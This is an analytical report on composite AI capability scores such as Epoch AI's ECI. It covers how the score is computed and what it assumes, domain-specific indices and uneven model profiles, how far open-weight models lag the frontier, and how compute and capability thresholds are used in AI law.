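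### What an adequate test would need

This work neither establishes nor rules out that the general factor weakens among the strongest models. A better test would include only one entry per base model and use benchmarks on which even the best models miss many questions and the weaker ones still answer some correctly.

All the models should come from a single release window, perhaps six months. The sample should include small, cheap models as well as the largest ones, so that ability varies enough to study. Within a short window, that variation comes mostly from size and training rather than release date.

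The analysis should then let both the loadings and the error variances change with general ability, as in the moderated factor models that psychologists use. Comparing the two can distinguish range restriction, which leaves both unchanged when they are measured in fixed units, from a ceiling, which shrinks both. If strong models are more specialized, either the loadings should fall without the error variances shrinking, or the error variances should grow. Common capability scales can't show these patterns because they give each model one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes one such scale, mentions a version with several dimensions only as future work.

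The hardest requirement to meet is having enough models. The table shows how many each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups in the correlation between two benchmarks, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Correlation, weaker models | Correlation, stronger models | Models needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .90 | .43 | 19 |
| .90 | .73 | 57 |
| .80 | .60 | 99 |
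| .34 | .26 | About 2,000 |

The first row is the drop from Krakauer's second period to the fourth, and the second row is the drop from the second period to the third. The last row is the difference between low- and high-scoring Irish schoolchildren. Using many benchmarks at once would reduce these numbers somewhat, but a model with changing loadings and error variances has more quantities to estimate, which would raise them again.

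There aren't enough frontier models for most of this. Amin's 23 separate releases over 22 months average about six per half-year, so a six-month window would hold fewer models than Krakauer had in the third period. Including weaker models helps a good deal. Zhu's data include 89 base models with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and splitting them in half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from .80 to about .45. But the models come from more than one release window, so the analysis would have to adjust for date, and Zhu's adjustment was already so uncertain that its effect could have been zero. Zhu has published the data, so a first attempt would be worthwhile, but it could detect only a very large effect.

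Published results cover more models, but many scores are missing. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the overall capability of more than 750 models, but they had been tested on different benchmarks, so the residuals after accounting for overall capability had too many missing values for a factor analysis.

Data on individual questions would help show whether a trend comes from tasks that have become too easy, which total scores cannot reveal. Sha and Zhao examined 134 AI agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, the effective number of dimensions fell by 28%, the opposite of what we would expect if capabilities were differentiating. But the trend vanished on 70 tasks where the spread of results had hardly changed, so it seems to have come from tasks that had become too easy or otherwise lost their spread.

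Question-level data can also separate a real weakness in one field from bad luck on a few questions. But these data are scarce, and Zhu found readable question-level logs for only five benchmarks. A study of 20 models also still has a sample size of 20, even if each model answers 10,000 questions.

With precise scores, a researcher could run a simpler test by measuring how much each model's domain scores vary around its overall level, then checking whether this variation increases with overall ability. If the correlation were .5, about 30 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Noise is probably not the main obstacle among the strongest models. Zhu's estimates of overall capability are more than twice as precise for the strongest fifth of models as for the weakest fifth, because companies test their best models on more benchmarks. The test would still need domain scores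 on a common scale and several hard benchmarks in each domain, all run the same way on every model.

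## How a composite capability score is computed and what it assumes

Most frontier models have scores on only a few benchmarks, and rarely on the same few. Averaging each model's scores would favor models that took easy benchmarks, and factor analysis needs a more complete table of scores. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to handle these gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, explains the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain.

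Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped logistic curve that psychologists use for test questions, applied to whole benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

| α(C − D) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
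| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can probably do most of the others, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower slope.

The fitting program starts with only the scores. It sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

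Benchmark scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. The expected scores stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

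For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The paper puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, so the conversion is roughly

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 scores 2.51 on the paper's scale, which converts to an ECI score of 146.7. Epoch AI lists it at 147.1. The ECI scale has no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

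### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

The index can compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the older one's difficulty is set at 0. A 2022 model scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 0. A 2024 model scores 82% on it, so its capability is 1.5. The 2024 model also scores 18% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1.5 units above the model's capability, at 3. If a 2026 model then scores 50% on the newer benchmark, its capability is 3, which is 3 units above the 2022 model's.

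An error in one score carries through the same chain of estimates. Suppose the 2024 model had seen some of the older benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its estimated capability should then have been 1, the newer benchmark's difficulty 2.5, and the 2026 model's capability also 2.5. The 2026 model's estimate is therefore half a unit too high, even though that model never took the older benchmark.

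In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a single connecting model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, though changing this cutoff made little difference to their results. The public index uses the same minimum. The links are weakest at the top of the scale because the newest benchmarks have few high scores. Most scores on these benchmarks fall on the flat bottom of the curve, so Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard the benchmarks are.

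In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable different values of each score are. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. The new method gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Scores for AI models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

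That average may hide larger changes for some models. The title of a post by Tim H (2026) identifies one weakness: *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally implies infinite capability. Clipping the score to 99% implies a capability of D + 4.6/α, while clipping it to 99.9% implies D + 6.9/α. The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so this choice could matter most for the models a threshold is meant to identify.

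### A generalist and a specialist with the same score

Suppose three benchmarks, in law, programming and biology, have the same slope and difficulty. (The index would require a fourth, but three keep the arithmetic short.) A generalist model scores 70% on each. A specialist scores 50% in law, 65% in programming and 95% in biology.

Both models get the same capability under the 2025 method. Since the three benchmarks have identical curves, any value of C predicts the same score on all of them, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average. Both models average 70%. The natural logarithm of .70/.30 is .85, so

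C = D + .85/α

for both. But a model as good at everything as the specialist is at biology would score 95% throughout. The logarithm of .95/.05 is 2.94, which would give it C = D + 2.94/α.

The gap between the two values is 2.1/α. With a slope of α = 3, that would be 0.7 units, or about 17 ECI points. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the specialist's biology capability would be more than a year ahead of its overall score.

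Averaging percentages also lowers the specialist's composite score. Converting its three scores to capability separately gives D, D + .62/α and D + 2.94/α, which average D + 1.19/α. The fit gives only D + .85/α because the curve is so flat near 95% that a large advantage in biology adds few percentage points. Discounting scores near a ceiling is reasonable because luck accounts for more of the differences there. The discount improves an estimate of general capability but makes the estimate worse at revealing an exceptional strength.

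Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low, which follows from the same arithmetic. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, and they chose one number mainly for simplicity.

The assumption still works fairly well on the benchmarks they used. The predicted scores account for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures are for scores used in the fit, so predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse. The fact that the method produces a single score for each model is not evidence for the assumption, because it would do so even if half the benchmarks measured one skill and half measured an unrelated one.

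### Choosing the benchmarks means choosing the weights

How much biology counts relative to programming in Epoch AI's index depends on which benchmarks are included, how steep their slopes are, and where a model falls on each curve. Nobody sets these weights by hand. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, one where a model is expected to score 95% affects its capability estimate only about a fifth as strongly as one where it is expected to score 50%.

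The number of benchmarks in each field matters more. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty is much like doubling its weight, even though the questions are the same. The table gives α(C − D) for the two imaginary models under this and similar choices.

| Benchmarks in the fit | Generalist | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law, programming and biology | .85 | .85 |
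| Biology counted twice | .85 | 1.17 |
| Law counted twice | .85 | .62 |
| Law left out | .85 | 1.39 |

The generalist's score is the same whichever benchmarks are used, while the specialist can finish well ahead or well behind. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters most for unusual models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

A model's ability in a field with few benchmarks can also change a lot without changing its composite score much. For example, a model might score 70% on ten such benchmarks, only one of which is in biology. If further training raises its biology score to 95% and leaves the others at 70%, its average rises to 72.5%, and its overall capability rises from D + 0.85/α to D + 0.97/α. This increase is about 6% of the increase in its biology capability, measured on the same scale.

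Benchmark names are only a rough guide to what went into the score, since a biology benchmark may mostly test careful reading. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure. The index can't do this because it uses only the average score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues used averages because question-level results are often unavailable, and they suggest moving to such data in future.

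Some of the averages come from the companies that built the models. A developer can leave out a bad result. In the last row of the table, dropping law raises the specialist's score from .85 to 1.39. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include unflattering results. Independent testing helps less when a developer has tuned a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

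As Lewis (2026) understands it in *General capability*, the ECI deliberately ignores vision benchmarks for models that can't process images. Counting them as zero would penalize a text-only model for something it was never built to do. As a result, two models with the same ECI may differ in whether they can process images.

A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a new benchmark or a new model's results can shift the estimates for old ones. The anchors make these shifts more noticeable in the highest scores. A score of 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 2.2 times the distance between the two anchor models. If new data increased the estimated distance between the anchors by 5% but didn't change the record-holder's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record-holder's score would fall from 174 to about 172. That hardly matters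 for a ranking, but a legal limit would have to specify which version of the index it uses.

### Whether ten points always mean the same amount

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about may not increase linearly with the index.

A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal intervals like this. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because a few extra percentage points might represent a tiny improvement or a huge one. The ECI converts these percentages into a capability score whose intervals appear equal, but according to Lewis, that equality comes from the logistic curve the index assumes.

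Suppose we stretch the ECI scale above 140, so that every model above 140 moves twice as far from it. If we stretch the upper part of every benchmark's curve to match, all the expected scores stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. The method rules out the stretched scale only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, apart from its position and slope.

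The data give little support to the logistic curve in particular. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Improving from 50% to 73% takes about as much capability as improving from 88% to 95% on the logistic curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line.

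Lewis concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same, and worries more about the benchmarks changing along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the best current models. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which those models do best. That could skew the scale toward their strengths and make progress look faster than it was.

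Epoch AI reports that the frontier has recently gained 14 ECI points a year, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. In a separate analysis, it finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics: the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis suggests that all three metrics may share the same fault. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's tasks also come from separate sets, and the harder tasks probably separate models more sharply. WeirdML, the metric that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope.

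This is suggestive at most, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. We would also see steeper slopes if the newer benchmarks really were more discriminating and the method had correctly allowed for that. Reasoning models could have sped up progress and prompted new benchmarks at the same time.

Time horizons aren't a more reliable scale. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that, measured in minutes, this increase is larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, at five ECI points per doubling, it is worth only about 6.5 points. But equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that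 take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Psychometricians usually reply that the test items should be chosen more carefully. If every benchmark had the same slope, a one-unit gain in capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them, so the intervals would have a definite meaning. Lewis accepts this but argues that the scale would then measure success at answering benchmark questions, and equal steps in that success need not be equal steps in, say, mathematical ability.

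There is also evidence against Epoch AI's claim about impressiveness. Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps mostly reflect the method's assumptions.

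The objection matters little for a simple limit, such as a ban on training models that score above 175, because the index only has to put models in the right order, and stretching the scale doesn't change the order. Lewis reports that ECI scores correlate about .97 with models' ranks. The objection matters much more for a rule that limits how many points a company may gain in a year. It also matters more for a safety margin, because ten points below a dangerous level may not leave as much room at 170 as it did at 130.

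### Versions at Anthropic and METR

Anthropic has an internal version of the index, the AECI, which people now use as evidence in the debate over whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimates that progress on the AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence of this.

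A ratio of growth rates, such as 1.9, doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, so it is easier to compare across indexes than a score is. But it does depend on each point representing the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. If an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, but the later points each represent half as much capability as the earlier ones, capability growth didn't accelerate.

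Random variation can also look like a change of pace. When Ho and colleagues ran their test for acceleration on simulated data with a steady trend, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's estimate may have a different error rate, but a break in an index is best treated as a reason to look for other evidence.

METR had access to such evidence inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions.

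METR reports its own index, the MCI, alongside time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The update covers publicly available models and concentrates on abilities that could accelerate AI research, which is narrower than the general capability the ECI measures. A high MCI therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a high ECI, and a limit set on one can't simply be converted into a limit on the other.

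## How far domain scores depart from the overall score, and why

Epoch AI also calculates its index for single domains, which recovers some of the detail lost in the general index's averaging. *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

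### Indices for mathematics, software and cyber

To calculate a domain index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. The model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. Because the minimum is only two, a single benchmark that happens to suit a model can raise its whole domain index.

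The method can't show that the whole field is improving faster in one domain than in others. Suppose every model's mathematical ability is exactly twice its general capability C. Its score on a mathematics benchmark then depends on α(2C − D), where α is the slope and D the difficulty. But

α(2C − D) = 2α(C − D/2)

so the general index explains the same scores by giving the benchmark twice the slope and half the difficulty. When Epoch AI re-estimates capability from the mathematics benchmarks, it gets C back, and every model's mathematics index equals its general index. Only models that are unusual for their overall level stand out.

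According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's Claude models have scored higher in software than overall, and lower in mathematics. But in May 2026 the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a gap equivalent to less than a month of progress. Earlier Claude models had larger gaps.

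Cyber needs a different procedure because the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. A model could therefore get much better at hacking without moving the index much. Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks, fits a new joint index with its older least-squares method, and then re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber scores.

Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found it around seven months ahead of the trend on an earlier version of the cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. That is the largest departure in any of these domain results, but it is measured against the cyber trend, not the model's own general score. If Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in everything, its profile was not uneven. An early version of the model has a score on the cyber index but not on the general index, so a rule based on the general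 index could not have been applied to it.

### The "Claudiness" component

A domain index depends on someone choosing which benchmarks to group, but principal component analysis can reveal groupings from the scores themselves. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the general index.

Burnham's first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, and twelve benchmarks, weighted between .19 and .30, made up most of the total. Zhu's first component accounted for much more of the variance, 79%, perhaps because Burnham's benchmarks were more varied and included games and computer-aided design. The table shows the largest weights on the second component.

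| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | .42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | .37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | .35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | .33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting the path of a ball in a picture | −.28 |
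| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −.26 |

A model scores high on this component if, for its overall level, it is good at agentic tasks, which take many steps, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini were both among the lowest, so the component seems to reflect which company built a model more than how capable it is.

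Burnham does not report how much variance this component explains and calls it borderline significant under parallel analysis. Burnham's method for filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the component, because it estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar scores, and for a Claude model those may often be other Claude models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the index, are at opposite ends of Burnham's component. Epoch AI's description of its method suggests that it uses the same anchors within each domain. If so, neither model's domain scores can differ from its general score, even though both models are among the most uneven.

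### Equal scores, unequal eyesight

Newer tests support the claim about vision. In the October 2026 *Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the general index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested all four on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

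The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the main scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| Model | General index | All families | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 77% | 87% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 50% | 71% | 31% |
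| GPT-6 Astra | Joint first | 83% | 93% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Joint first | 63% | 75% | 52% |

In each pair, the Claude model is more than 20 points behind on vision. The strict rule magnifies small differences. On a single try, Fable 5.1 answered 86% of the questions correctly and Argon answered 94%. Refusals lowered each Claude model's overall score by about four and a half points, which explains only a small part of the gap.

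All 18 models in the study made most of their mistakes on images, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception. That figure partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% include an image and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed. A comparison with people on a larger set of candidate questions is more telling. People were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%), while models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematics to 83% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

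The study gives no sign that profiles become more or less even as models improve, though its estimates are rough because it used only 40 families of mathematics questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, scored 8 points lower on vision than on mathematics, while Fable 5.1 scored 40 points lower. Astra's gap is smaller in points because its mathematics score is close to the ceiling. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 1.8 and 1.7 units.

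### Comparing models with people and with tasks

Correlations between benchmarks can't reveal a weakness that all models share to the same degree, because factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers. One remedy is to include people among the test-takers, as a group of researchers did in September 2026 with a version of the ECI that gives each model four abilities instead of one. Every benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and the expected score rises with the weighted sum of the abilities along an S-shaped curve, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

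The people ranged from average adults to committees of experts, in nine groups. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- Scientific knowledge and reasoning. The best models were ahead of every human group. On a test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, experts scored 60.5% and the best model 87.5%. The researchers think this says more about breadth of recall than about doing science.
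- Fluid intelligence, measured mostly by abstract puzzles. Models had probably passed average people but not experts.
- Agentic capabilities. The best models were about level with skilled generalists.
- Legacy question answering. Nobody had run the main benchmarks on recent models, so the comparison with people means little.

The analysis had only 6% of the possible scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. To get the runs to agree, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption also pushes all four abilities up together, so the result isn't independent evidence on whether they rise together.

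Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did. Some of that improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths are nearly the opposite of the models', so the models may not differ from one another in four separate ways.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared models with the demands of each question. They wrote scales for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and the time a person would need. They then used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people.

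To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers used only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science knowledge. They plotted the model's success rate against the level of that demand and found the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of these questions correctly, and its half-success level was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would push the percentage below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3.

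Repeating this for all 18 demands gives an ability profile, which can explain individual failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, it will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings, and it also worked on kinds of task it had not seen. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time.

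A model's profile doesn't change when new models appear, whereas factors can. The ADeLe Team, who maintain these scales, point out that earlier analyses of AI models found one, two or three factors depending on the models and benchmarks. They also call it inconsistent to say that models have so few underlying capabilities and yet are "jagged," meaning strong at some hard tasks and weak at some easy ones. But the two claims seem compatible. Suppose every model were excellent at recalling facts and poor at counting objects, and models that did better at one also did better at the other. One factor would then describe the differences between models, and every model would still be jagged by human standards.

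The published profiles cover only text and only 15 models, the most capable of which is OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so they provide little evidence about the current frontier. But for a regulator, the approach has an advantage over domain indices because its scale is tied to the tasks. If every leading model learned to help beginners make a pathogen in the same month, a biology index built like Epoch AI's might barely change, while scores on the task-based scale would rise.

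### Open-weight models lag more in some domains

Another measure of unevenness is how many months a group of models trails the frontier in each domain. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from Artificial Analysis and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In cyber the lag appears to be about twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cyber index, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

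These figures come from different models, indices and dates. From January to May 2026, the average lag on Epoch AI's own general index was four months, so the choice of index accounts for part of the difference between three months and six or seven.

Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a better comparison because its general and cyber lags can be measured on the same date. When Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind on Raschka's general measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three new networks as a closed model from June. Kimi therefore lagged by four to five months in cyber, compared with about two months on the general measure. Three networks are a small sample, but the difference is in the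 same direction as before.

Open-weight models may lag further in cyber than on the general index because their developers tune them to well-known public tests, not because they neglect cyber. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and nine public ones. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks but only four to six on the public ones. If developers do tune to public tests, the general index understates the true lag, and the cyber figure may be closer to the lag across all domains.

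A sudden advance by closed models can also lengthen a lag. Counting back six to seven months from Barry's October figure gives March or April 2026, around when Mythos Preview appeared, so open-weight developers may just have been slow to match one exceptional model. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag at six to ten months through most of 2025, before that advance, and at four to seven months in July 2026.

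Vision shows a similar lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that such models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. But a lag is a poor measure of danger. The same page reports that GLM-5.3, though months behind in cyber, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

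### What holds domains together

Burnham offers two explanations for the strong first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

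Training on broad collections of text is one plausible common cause. Zhou and colleagues found that model size largely determined knowledge in all five areas they measured, from natural science to everyday life. A developer who builds a larger model would then improve its knowledge of biology and history together, without choosing to.

Training models to reason at length also seems to help in several domains. In the same study, reasoning models were better than other models at mathematics, logic, forming abstractions and, more surprisingly, working out what other people think. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause. Kelly and colleagues isolated the effect better by varying how much a single model reasoned. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on mathematics and symbols fell from 98% to 55%, but its vision score fell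 only from 70% to 67%. Reasoning may therefore raise scores together in the domains that depend on text, while doing little for vision.

Copying between companies could also make models more alike. The evidence comes from small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. Zhou and colleagues found that these small models shared R1's advantage in reasoning, but their knowledge still depended on their size. A company that trained a model on a rival's outputs might therefore match the rival's reasoning sooner than its knowledge. We can only guess how much copying contributes to the similarity of today's frontier models.

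### What drives them apart

After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at chosen tasks. Burnham notes that they are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries, and considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claudiness component. If skills transferred freely, developers would have less reason to pay for each industry separately. Burnham acknowledges that the training might transfer well anyway.

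Product strategy influences which tasks developers prioritize. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were for a long time weaker at advanced mathematics. That gap had nearly closed by Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have started to invest in mathematics, or improvements in coding may have carried over to it, but we can't tell which from the scores.

Training on user feedback could widen such differences. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback, and that investment in efficient open models for single domains will grow. If the first prediction is right, each company's models would improve most at the tasks its own customers use them for.

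Tools and computing budgets affect some domains more than others, and they can change a score without any change to the model. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking ability by how long the same tasks take a person. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. This measure had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the 5.7 months by which open-weight models lagged in the study.

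Developers can also weaken a domain on purpose by removing dangerous material, such as detailed virology, from the training data. In principle, this should lower a model's biology score while hardly affecting a general index that contains few biology benchmarks. None of the indices or profiles above tests this, so the size of the effect is conjecture. Refusals can also lower the biology score, but the model keeps the ability, and someone who gets around the refusals can still use it.

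The most uneven systems are those built for one science. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can't answer a question about law or write a program. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized tools like AlphaFold, so general models haven't replaced the specialized ones. Specialized systems can't be tested on most of the benchmarks in a composite score, so they would usually have no composite score to compare with a general threshold.

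## Thresholds in law and in company safety frameworks

None of the main AI laws uses a composite score such as the ECI to decide which models it covers. Laws that rely on a single number usually use training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Company safety frameworks mostly use domain-specific thresholds, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

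Compute thresholds usually trigger scrutiny, requiring the developer to notify a regulator, test the model or publish a report, while capability thresholds usually trigger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft. A crude measure is easier to justify for scrutiny than for safeguards, because scrutinizing a harmless model wastes some testing, whereas applying safeguards to it may mean that biologists lose access to a useful tool.

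Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about 1,000 chips running for a year to reach the European legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and about 10,000 to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time.

### The European Union

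The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

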